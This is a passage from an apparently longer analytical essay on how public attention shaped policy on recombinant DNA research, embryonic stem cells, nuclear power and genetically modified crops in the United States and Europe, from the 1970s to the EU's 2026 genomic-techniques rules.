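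The freeze falls outside the four initiatives, so it is closer to an independent test of Graham's scale. Most national polls in 1982 and 1983 put support for a mutual freeze above 70 per cent, high enough on the scale to make the government act. Reagan and Congress must have known about those polls, but the United States did not adopt a freeze. Support did fall sharply when pollsters suggested that a freeze would leave the Soviets with an advantage, as Reagan told voters it would.

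## Recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells: public attention to laboratory research

Most Americans had not heard of nuclear weapons until the weapons had destroyed two cities. In the later disputes over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and embryonic stem cells from 2001, the public paid attention while the research was still confined to laboratories. The recombinant DNA dispute produced many federal bills but no federal law. In the stem cell dispute, voters in one state set a research budget themselves.

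### Gene splicing and the moratorium

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen sites with restriction enzymes. The cuts left "sticky" ends, so a piece of DNA from one organism would attach to a piece from another. Scientists could put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that researchers feared they might make a germ more virulent or resistant to antibiotics, and that it might then spread among people.

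In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and one of his students wanted to see whether bacteria would copy the combined DNA. The first objection came from another scientist, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who telephoned Berg to tell him how dangerous this might be. Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could assess the hazards, asked the NIH to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, that he knew of no scientist who broke this voluntary moratorium.

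### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The invitation-only meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants. Of these, 21 were journalists, and nearly all the rest came from research, government and industrial institutions. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

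Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH the year of the conference, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that on the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that government would insist on being involved. One described the lawsuits that a laboratory accident might bring, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

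The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day. Only four or five raised their hands against it, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Lederberg had warned earlier in the week that the recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". The statement allowed most experiments to resume under precautions matched to their estimated danger, including secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The day after the vote, a new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

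Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private" (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). He proposed a commission to study new biomedical research. His bill passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House.

Fredrickson issued the full NIH guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out four levels of laboratory, from ordinary benches for harmless organisms to sealed rooms with airlocks for dangerous ones. He chose guidelines over regulations because the NIH could revise guidelines quickly as knowledge grew. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their NIH grants, which paid for the vast majority of the work. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought it was a conflict of interest for the NIH to both promote the research and police it.

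### The Cambridge hearings

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA before an overflowing audience. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work, and a local weekly had published an exposé. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with Harvard, asking its scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. According to Time's *Doomsday* (1977), he warned that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory.

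At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says it covered only experiments that needed the two most secure types of laboratory. The council later extended it by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

The council also asked for a citizens' review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager explained that he had decided against filling it with supporters and opponents of the research. Its eight members spent the autumn on the question and recommended letting the experiments proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. For example, Cambridge City Council's ordinance of February 1977 required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to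 Stay* reported that he then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous.

Public attention delayed some experiments in one city by seven months and led to rules that Time called only slightly stricter than the national ones. The citizens on the board, who studied the matter closely, took a position closer to the scientists' than to the mayor's. But this was only one board, and nobody can tell whether Cambridge residents in general agreed with it.

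Several other places followed with local rules, including Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Princeton in New Jersey, and there were state laws in Maryland and New York, according to Spivak and colleagues. Biologists had some success in resisting such measures. In the summer of 1977 they lobbied New York's governor, Hugh Carey, to veto a restrictive bill, and he did so on grounds of academic freedom, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

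### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Local restrictions gave universities a reason to want a federal law. The first and most modest bill came from Fredrickson's own staff, who mainly wanted federal rules to override state and local ones. More ambitious bills soon displaced it. Spivak and colleagues counted 14 different proposals between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. In March 1977, when protesters disrupted a meeting on the subject at the National Academy of Sciences, people in Washington assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it would contain.

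Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission with power to license and inspect laboratories, alarmed scientists most. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's eleven members would have been from outside biology, and that a third of each local safety committee would have had to come from outside both biology and the institution. A House bill was narrower. Zimmerman's summary for the subcommittee that handled it, *The Recombinant DNA Act*, describes a two-year measure to extend the NIH's safety rules to all laboratories, including private ones that received no federal money.

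The scientists' campaign against the Senate bill drew on experience gained since 1973. The biologist Halvorson argued that adding foreign DNA to bacteria either had not changed their ability to cause disease or had reduced it. He also objected that the bill gave laypeople too much authority. Researchers at the 1977 Gordon Conference, an annual scientific meeting, sent Congress a letter with 137 signatures, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation. Sullivan noted at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that the bills were advancing just as many of those who had first raised the alarm were deciding that the work was safe.

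Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977 and had withdrawn his support for it by October. The House worked on a compromise into 1978, but Congress passed no bill. House members disagreed over how far federal standards should override local ones, and Harvard, after its experience in Cambridge, lobbied for federal control. According to Xconomy, animosity between the chair of the full House committee and the chair of the subcommittee working on the bill was another obstacle.

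Meanwhile, revised NIH guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* and gave universities more responsibility for enforcement. Around the same time, Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, expanded the advisory committee to include lay members and a lay chair. Fredrickson accepted this reluctantly and later thought it had calmed the politics. By about 1982 the NIH had delegated most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

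### Why no law followed

Most of the bills came after scientists had begun to regulate themselves through Asilomar and the NIH guidelines. Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines probably prompted the bills by showing that the technique had become practical. Some legislators found the rules too weak, and critics complained that the NIH had allowed only about four months for public discussion. But by 1977 a working system existed, backed by the NIH's control of grants, so laboratories would still have rules if a bill died. Without those rules, Congress might have found it harder not to act.

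Fading attention fits the dates less well as an explanation for the bills' failure. Attention faded in Cambridge after February 1977, and the review board stopped meeting, but in national politics Kennedy retreated while the press was still interested. On 30 September 1977 the journal *Science* revealed that researchers in San Francisco had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. Newspapers covered the breach for months, and senators questioned those involved in November. If attention had been keeping the bills alive, this coverage and questioning should have revived them.

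Evidence that the risk was low is a more plausible explanation for the relaxed rules. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, changed his mind about the danger, which is significant because he had been among the most cautious. In 1974 he sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions and pledged to stop some of his own experiments. By April 1977 he had written to the NIH that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed little danger. A scientific conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a similar conclusion that year. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, notes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that several industrialised countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. Quarrels in the US Congress or a change of mood in Cambridge are unlikely to explain that, though scientists everywhere also had the same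 interest in fewer restrictions.

That interest makes it hard to separate the evidence from the lobbying. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) complained that supporters of the research had "barraged the press and Congress" and that junior faculty who objected endangered their careers. The biologist Ursula Goodenough said she left the controversy because she felt under pressure. Watson campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the dispute in Europe. Nobody has since traced an outbreak to the technique, so the campaigners seem to have been right about the danger, though they would probably have campaigned just as hard with weaker evidence.

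Spivak and colleagues suggest that there was little demand for a law. Most voters may never have cared much about the issue, rather than having lost interest in it. The hearings and protests show that some people did pay attention, mostly activists and people in university towns. Once the scientists had an answer on safety, Kennedy could drop his bill without much fear of losing votes. Voters' limited interest probably did not stop the bills by itself, but it left legislators free to be persuaded by the people who knew the subject best.

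Political attention had a clearer effect on timing. Walters thinks that Califano and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator may have slowed the revision of the guidelines, as may the NIH's failure to include a clear procedure for revising them. He estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Attention could also return when the work changed. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that in November 1980 the Cambridge council revived its dormant board to consider manufacturing with recombinant DNA. In June 1982 a technician at the Cambridge firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was negotiating with the city over a pilot factory. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the local industry, describes how the firm's president took water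 samples from sewers and answered pointed questions from officials.

### What Asilomar left out

Some historians think scientists influenced the debate most by shaping what it was about. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that people had been arguing about the new biology since around 1960, over much larger questions than laboratory safety. The geneticist Hermann Muller proposed improving human heredity with sperm from eminent men, and looked forward to cloning people such as Einstein. Critics objected to this view of human nature and asked who would have the authority to choose. In Brandt's account, Asilomar narrowed the discussion to laboratory risks and how to regulate them. When members of the public later raised human genetic engineering, molecular biologists dismissed it as science fiction, although scientists had promoted it in the 1960s.

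Berg and Maxine Singer, both organisers of the Asilomar meeting, reply in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that they left these questions out on purpose. They argue that there was too little time, that applications to human beings were too speculative to discuss usefully, and that a possible threat to public health was urgent. They also think the public debate that followed helped build support for a measured approach, in which officials could start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in.

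The reply is stronger on urgency than on prematurity. Only five years later, in July 1980, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, broke federal rules by putting recombinant DNA into two people with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The NIH committee began preparing to review human gene therapy in the mid-1980s. But changes that children would inherit, which worried many critics most, remained out of reach for much longer.

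The narrow question also had the advantage that experiments could answer it. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with research on fetuses and embryos, where opponents had moral objections that no experiment could resolve. Congress fought over that research for decades.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, so doctors hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. Scientists obtain them by taking apart an embryo a few days old. The cells can then keep dividing in a dish for years as a "line" that many laboratories share. People who regard an embryo as a human life oppose the extraction, however useful the cells may be.

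Since 1996, Congress's annual spending bills had barred the NIH from funding research that destroyed embryos, though private laboratories could still do it. Cook-Deegan found that earlier limits on funding for in vitro fertilisation research had pushed it into private clinics, where the government could not control or even monitor it.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on existing stem cell lines, but not on any created after that date. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan et al., 2015) describes the effect as a small amount of funding for a subset of the older lines and none for new ones. The policy allowed the first federal grants for this research, though it is usually, and correctly, called a restriction.

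Polls gave Bush little guidance. Shortly before the announcement, Gallup let people say that they did not know enough about federal funding to have an opinion, and more than half did. In later years, around six in ten Americans told Gallup that research on embryonic stem cells was morally acceptable. Congress voted in 2006 and 2007 to fund work on newer lines, but Bush vetoed both bills. National policy therefore did not follow majority opinion even after the subject had become well known. Bush's own convictions and the strong feelings of abortion opponents are more likely explanations than public indifference.

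### California's Proposition 71

California lets citizens put proposed laws to a popular vote, so residents who wanted more research could bypass both Washington and the state legislature. Robert Klein, a housing developer with relatives who had autoimmune diseases, was a chief author of one such measure, Proposition 71. He ran the campaign from his own company and made the largest donation, $3 million. In November 2004, 59 per cent of voters approved the measure.

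Proposition 71 authorised the state to borrow $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research and buildings. It gave priority to work on human embryonic stem cells and wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution. It also set up a new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to award the grants. Klein became chairman of its governing board.

Voters had decided how much to spend, where and on which field, which they rarely do for science. It is less certain how far they were endorsing embryo research in particular. On the same day, 58 per cent of Californians approved Proposition 61, which authorised $750 million in bonds for children's hospitals. The two results are so close that many people may simply have been willing to borrow for medicine. The stem cell proposal came from a small group with money and a personal stake in the result, much like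 the disease advocates whom Best studied.

Other states responded through their legislatures. Connecticut committed $100 million in 2005 and New York $600 million in 2007. New Jersey had been one of the first states to support the research, but in 2007 its voters rejected a plan to borrow $450 million for it. Public votes could therefore reduce research budgets as well as increase them.

### What happened to the research

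President Barack Obama repealed the 2001 limits on 9 March 2009. By then researchers could compare American output with that of other countries. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) counted publications. They used RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off, as a comparison because governments had not discouraged work on it.

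| Period | US share of embryonic stem cell papers | US share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 22% | 47% |
| 2002–2005 | 30% | 39% |
| 2006–2008 | 31% | 34% |

The American share of stem cell papers rose under the limits, and over the whole period it was about three times that of Britain, the next most active country. These figures do not show that the limits were harmless, because the American share might have risen further without them. The first period is also a poor baseline. Few laboratories anywhere worked on these cells then, and the field received no federal grants before August 2001, so the table compares a period of no federal support with one of limited support.

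Other studies also found no lasting national decline. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found that the relative output of US laboratories did not fall, although the policy might have delayed some work after 2001. It suggests that other funding made up for the federal limits, and notes that state funding had exceeded the NIH's in some recent years. Vakili and colleagues found a brief lag and no significant effect on total output. They also found that the research became concentrated in a few states that funded it, and that American scientists collaborated more with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

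The subject of the research also shifted. Moon and Cho found that the United States did much worse at deriving new stem cell lines than in the rest of the field. One would expect this from the policy, which allowed scientists to use federal grants to study old lines but not to create or use new ones.

The federal limits therefore seem to have affected where the work was done and what it covered more than how much was done. Proposition 71 increased the total with borrowed money, which did not come directly out of other scientists' grants. Without it and the other state programmes, the federal limits might well have reduced the total. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in that case, and private donors might have filled some of the gap.

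The federal limits that had inspired the state programme ended in 2009, but the programme continued. In November 2020, Klein asked Californians to borrow another $5.5 billion for the agency, and 51 per cent voted yes.

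## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops: public opposition to a technology in use

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops were already on the market when opposition to them became widespread, whereas recombinant DNA and stem cells were still in the laboratory when people began to argue about them. Opponents of nuclear power and GM crops could therefore try to close power stations, block imports and keep products out of shops. People who believe that strong public opposition can stop a technology often cite these two cases. US utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops from late 1998 to 2004. Public opposition explains the European halt fairly well, but it explains much less of the American one, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

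### American opinion before and after Three Mile Island

Pollsters did not bother to ask Americans about nuclear power in the 1950s. Less than a quarter of the public opposed it in the early 1960s, and opposition averaged 25 to 30 per cent from 1970 to the mid-1970s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress. Surveys between 1976 and early 1979 found slightly over half in favour of building more plants, about 28 per cent against and 18 per cent unsure. But in October 1978 a Harris poll found 56 per cent against a plant in their own community and 35 per cent for it, a sharp reversal of Harris's earlier results.

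The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when faulty equipment and operators' mistakes let coolant escape from a reactor and part of the core melted. Local people received much less radiation than they get in a year from natural and medical sources. But officials contradicted one another for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

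After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the lead of supporters of more nuclear plants over opponents fell from 26 percentage points to 1 in Harris polls. It recovered to 19 points by August, dipped again in the autumn, and stood at 12 in January 1980. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, the review of more than forty polls that reports these figures, also found that opposition to a local plant hardly changed. Many of the opinions were weak. Opposition varied by as much as 40 points depending on how much assurance of safety the question contained, and about a third of people said they were undecided when a pollster offered that answer.

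Support fell further in the next few years. By 1983 only about a third of Americans wanted more plants and over half opposed them. *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Rosa, of Washington State University, analysed 26 years of polls and found that much of this change coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Opposition grew while the public was paying less attention to energy, which had dropped off the public agenda by 1982, according to *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* by Bisconti Research, a firm that specialises in nuclear polling.

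### Why the orders stopped

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists how many reactors US utilities ordered and cancelled each year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
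| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Utilities ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by then they had already cancelled 53 of the 124 they would eventually cancel. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Throughout the collapse in orders, more Americans favoured new plants than opposed them, so utilities were not following majority opinion.

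Slower growth in demand for electricity is probably the main reason. Demand grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in ten years, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil embargo of 1973, demand grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, a rate that would take 28 years to double it. Utilities usually aim to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but they had 27 per cent more in 1974 and 35 per cent more in 1975. In late 1974 they put off about half of all nuclear projects because of worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

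The average cost of building a reactor also more than doubled during the 1970s, after allowing for inflation, and the average building time rose from about five years to ten. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent soon after the accident, which hurt companies that had to borrow for a decade before they could sell any power. The peak came too late to explain the collapse of 1975, but it helps to explain the cancellations of the early 1980s. So does a 1978 law that let independent producers compete with utilities, because investors in a competitive market had to bear the risk of overruns that utilities had passed on to their customers.

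Opponents may have raised costs even while most people supported nuclear power. From the late 1960s, environmental concern led to rules that made both nuclear and coal plants more expensive. In 1971 a federal court told the Atomic Energy Commission to take wider account of environmental effects. An attentive minority could also use licensing hearings and lawsuits to delay a plant without persuading anyone else. But under the same federal rules, Duke Power finished a reactor in North Carolina in 1982 for $900 per kilowatt of capacity, less than a third of the cost of the Shoreham plant in New York. Koomey and Hultman add that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

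Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island halted the growth of the US fleet and stifled innovation, and that a larger fleet could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities had stopped pursuing that goal by 1975. The accident probably did more damage to plants already under construction and to the chance that orders would recover. In 1989 GAO, the audit office of Congress, concluded that the accident had hardened public opposition and led regulators to watch the industry more closely.

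### New rules and research money

Congress had reformed nuclear regulation before the accident. The AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had complained about the conflict of interest for years, but most people were worried about oil at the time.

After the accident, utilities improved operator training, redesigned control rooms and modified existing reactors, often because the NRC required it. The NRC granted no operating licences in 1979. It also required better emergency plans, which gave local governments a way to obstruct a finished plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan for Shoreham. The plant received its full licence in April 1989 and closed two months later without ever entering commercial service.

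State voters became more willing to restrict new nuclear plants. In 1976 seven states rejected proposals to do so, but Montana approved one in 1978, Oregon in 1980 and Massachusetts in 1982. These votes had little immediate effect because utilities were not planning new reactors. Closing a working reactor was less popular, and Maine voted against it in 1980 and 1982.

The industry could still win on technical questions after Three Mile Island. It had argued since 1973 that a reactor's emergency shutdown systems were extremely unlikely to fail, and its opposition led the NRC to delay a rule requiring extra equipment in case they did. In February 1983 the shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. Few voters could have known about the delayed rule, so Culpepper's quiet politics seems to have continued even after an accident that almost everyone had heard of.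 The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress turned against the stricter regulation in the 1990s, when nuclear power was seldom in the news.

Federal funding for nuclear research depended less on the accident at Three Mile Island than on concerns about weapons and cost, and the most important decisions came before the accident. Around 1970 nuclear energy received by far the largest share of federal energy research funds, according to the official history *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). Officials gave priority to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. A December 1973 plan would have given nuclear power more than $4 billion of a $10 billion research budget. In 1976 energy officials put conservation first, and in April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred the commercial breeder indefinitely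 because he feared that its plutonium would help other countries build weapons. The Senate ended the breeder demonstration project in 1983, after its estimated cost had risen several times over.

Public concern had a clearer effect on safety research. In 1964 the AEC began to study the worst accident that could happen at a large reactor, and its team estimated that it could kill as many as 45,000 people. The agency sent Congress a short letter instead of publishing the study. Ten years later, when reactor safety had become a national controversy, the agency published a draft of a three-year study by 60 scientists and engineers. Reviewers for the American Physical Society could then object that the draft counted only deaths in the first 24 hours and left out later cancers. The NRC carried out further studies after 1979. But much of the new safety spending went into plant equipment, which utilities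 and their customers paid for.

### France and Germany

France had little oil of its own. In March 1974, a few months after the oil embargo, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a rapid programme of reactors, which the state-owned utility would build. Parliament did not vote on it. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against a breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, where one protester died. Opponents stopped a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, which François Mitterrand cancelled after he became president in 1981. The rest of the programme continued, and by the mid-1980s reactors supplied about half the country's electricity, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*.

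Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97 per cent of French people had heard of the accident in Pennsylvania and that only 13 per cent thought a similar one could not happen in France. But the French government owned the utility, could raise money for it and had settled on a few standard designs. French opponents, unlike American ones, had no state referendums to use, and they had fewer chances to intervene in licensing. Costs rose in France too, but the government was willing to keep paying.

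Germany is closer to a case where attention changes while preferences stay much the same. Most Germans already opposed nuclear power, and in 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase it out. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government made the unpopular decision to extend the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and Germany's oldest reactors soon shut down. Her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens on 27 March, and in June parliament voted to close all the reactors by 2022.

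The speed of the reversal, two weeks before an important state election, suggests that Merkel was responding to voters. She said that an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk, which may also be true. The new timetable was close to the one in the 2002 law, so the reversal after Fukushima mainly restored a policy that an organised party had spent decades promoting.

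American opposition to nuclear power also rose after Fukushima. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) reported in April that 64 per cent opposed new plants, up from 53 per cent in 2008, and 33 per cent were in favour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia the following February. Public opposition had much less effect in the United States than in Germany. The country had no large anti-nuclear party, and few politicians expected to lose an election over reactors.

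### The revival of support for nuclear power

American support for nuclear power later recovered. Gallup found the public split 49 per cent to 49 in 2019, and clear majorities in favour by 2025. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* reports support at a record high in a 41-year series. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, with large majorities in both parties, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

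Demand for electricity has again been at least as important as opinion. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until September 2019. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* cites cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for the expected decline of nuclear power across the country. In September 2024 the reactor's owner announced plans to restart it to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. Public support has not solved the problem of cost, either. The two new reactors at Vogtle opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate.

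Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by then most Germans told pollsters that the closure was a mistake. Public pressure had helped bring about the 2011 decision to close them, but the later change in opinion did not reverse it. The operators had spent years preparing for the closure, and the Greens were back in government.

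### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

GM crops carry genes that scientists have added, for example to let a plant survive weedkiller. A 1990 EU law required companies to get approval for each new variety. The EU approved nine varieties between 1994 and 1998, mostly maize, soya and rapeseed, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, an article from Global Farmer Network, a group of farmers who favour the technology.

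Several events then made Europeans suspicious of official advice about food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year American GM soya began to arrive in European ports mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating. Austria banned an approved maize in February 1997, and the EU did not challenge the ban. Five more countries banned approved crops over the next three years.

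The controversy over genetically modified crops became intense in 1998. That October the EU approved two carnations, its last approvals for several years. The following June, France and Greece led calls for a de facto moratorium on new approvals and won backing from other governments, including Italy's and Denmark's, according to *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004), from the archive of the campaign group GMWatch. No law imposed the halt. A new crop needed enough votes from national governments, so ministers could stop it by withholding theirs. Opponents therefore only had to make ministers afraid to approve new crops, whereas Maine's campaigners had to persuade voters to close a working nuclear plant.

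The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The US government said the halt was based on political concerns, not health or safety, in a statement carried by Times Higher Education (2006). The three countries also accused the EU of protecting its own businesses. The EU replied that it had needed time to collect data from companies and decide how to update its rules, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*.

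In 2006 the WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed in practice. According to USTR, the US trade office, the panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The panel also found that the national bans lacked scientific support, since the EU's own scientists had assessed the crops favourably. It did not rule on whether GM foods in general were safe.

The ruling had little practical effect. The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004 with a sweetcorn made by the Swiss company Syngenta. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year. Greenpeace predicted that US companies would sell no more grain after the ruling, because European shoppers still did not want to buy it.

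### The same crops in the United States

American regulators decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any other food. Farmers began planting GM soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, and within about five years most of the country's soya was genetically modified. The public took little notice. In surveys in the early 2000s, most Americans said they had heard little about GM food, and many did not realise they were eating it.

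When pollsters asked whether companies should label GM food, however, large majorities said yes. Congress did nothing for years. Then Vermont passed a labelling law, and food companies asked Congress to prevent each state from setting its own rules. Within weeks of the law taking effect in July 2016, Congress passed a national standard that preempted it and allowed companies to put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan. The majority that wanted labels had waited about twenty years and got a weaker requirement than Vermont's. This fits the view that indifference lets organised interests set the terms of policy.

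Differences in attention do not fully explain why the two continents diverged. American companies owned many of the early GM seeds, and American farmers saved money by using them, while European shoppers got no obvious benefit. European officials had also lost more of the public's trust. If US regulators had faced a beef scandal like Europe's in 1996, American shoppers might have behaved more like Europeans.

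### Lost research and new labels

European research on GM crops declined during the halt. Researchers at the European Commission reported in 2003 that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. More than half of the private companies they surveyed had cancelled research projects. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for the European market. It said that too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. As with stem cells, much of the research probably moved elsewhere, but universities and small firms could not move as easily as BASF.

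People who think the opposition did harm also point to its effects on poorer countries. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe if GM grain got into its own crops. It is hard to estimate how many more useful crops scientists would have developed without the opposition. Most of the early varieties helped farmers control weeds and insects, and companies might have neglected poor countries' crops anyway.

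Opponents can reply that they won rules that companies would not have adopted voluntarily. In 2003 the EU adopted strict requirements for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. GMWatch's *WTO decision delayed by complexities of GM issue* (2005) argues that this openness made new approvals possible, though regulators had cleared only two products by June 2005. The labels gave shoppers a choice, but there is little evidence that they made food safer.

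Few shoppers used the labels, because supermarkets and food companies mostly removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label their products. The rules did not cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed, and Europe went on importing large amounts of GM soya for its livestock. A shopper who avoided GM food might therefore still buy chicken fed on GM soya without knowing it. Public opposition had most effect on what people could see, in fields and on supermarket shelves.

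### The 2026 rules on new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR let scientists change a plant's own DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing GM rules. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and national governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026, according to its *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

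The regulation divides these plants into two categories. *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, explains that category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and that the law will treat them much like conventional crops. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark New Genomic Techniques regulation* notes that category 2 plants stay under the older GM rules. The same distinction applies to imports.

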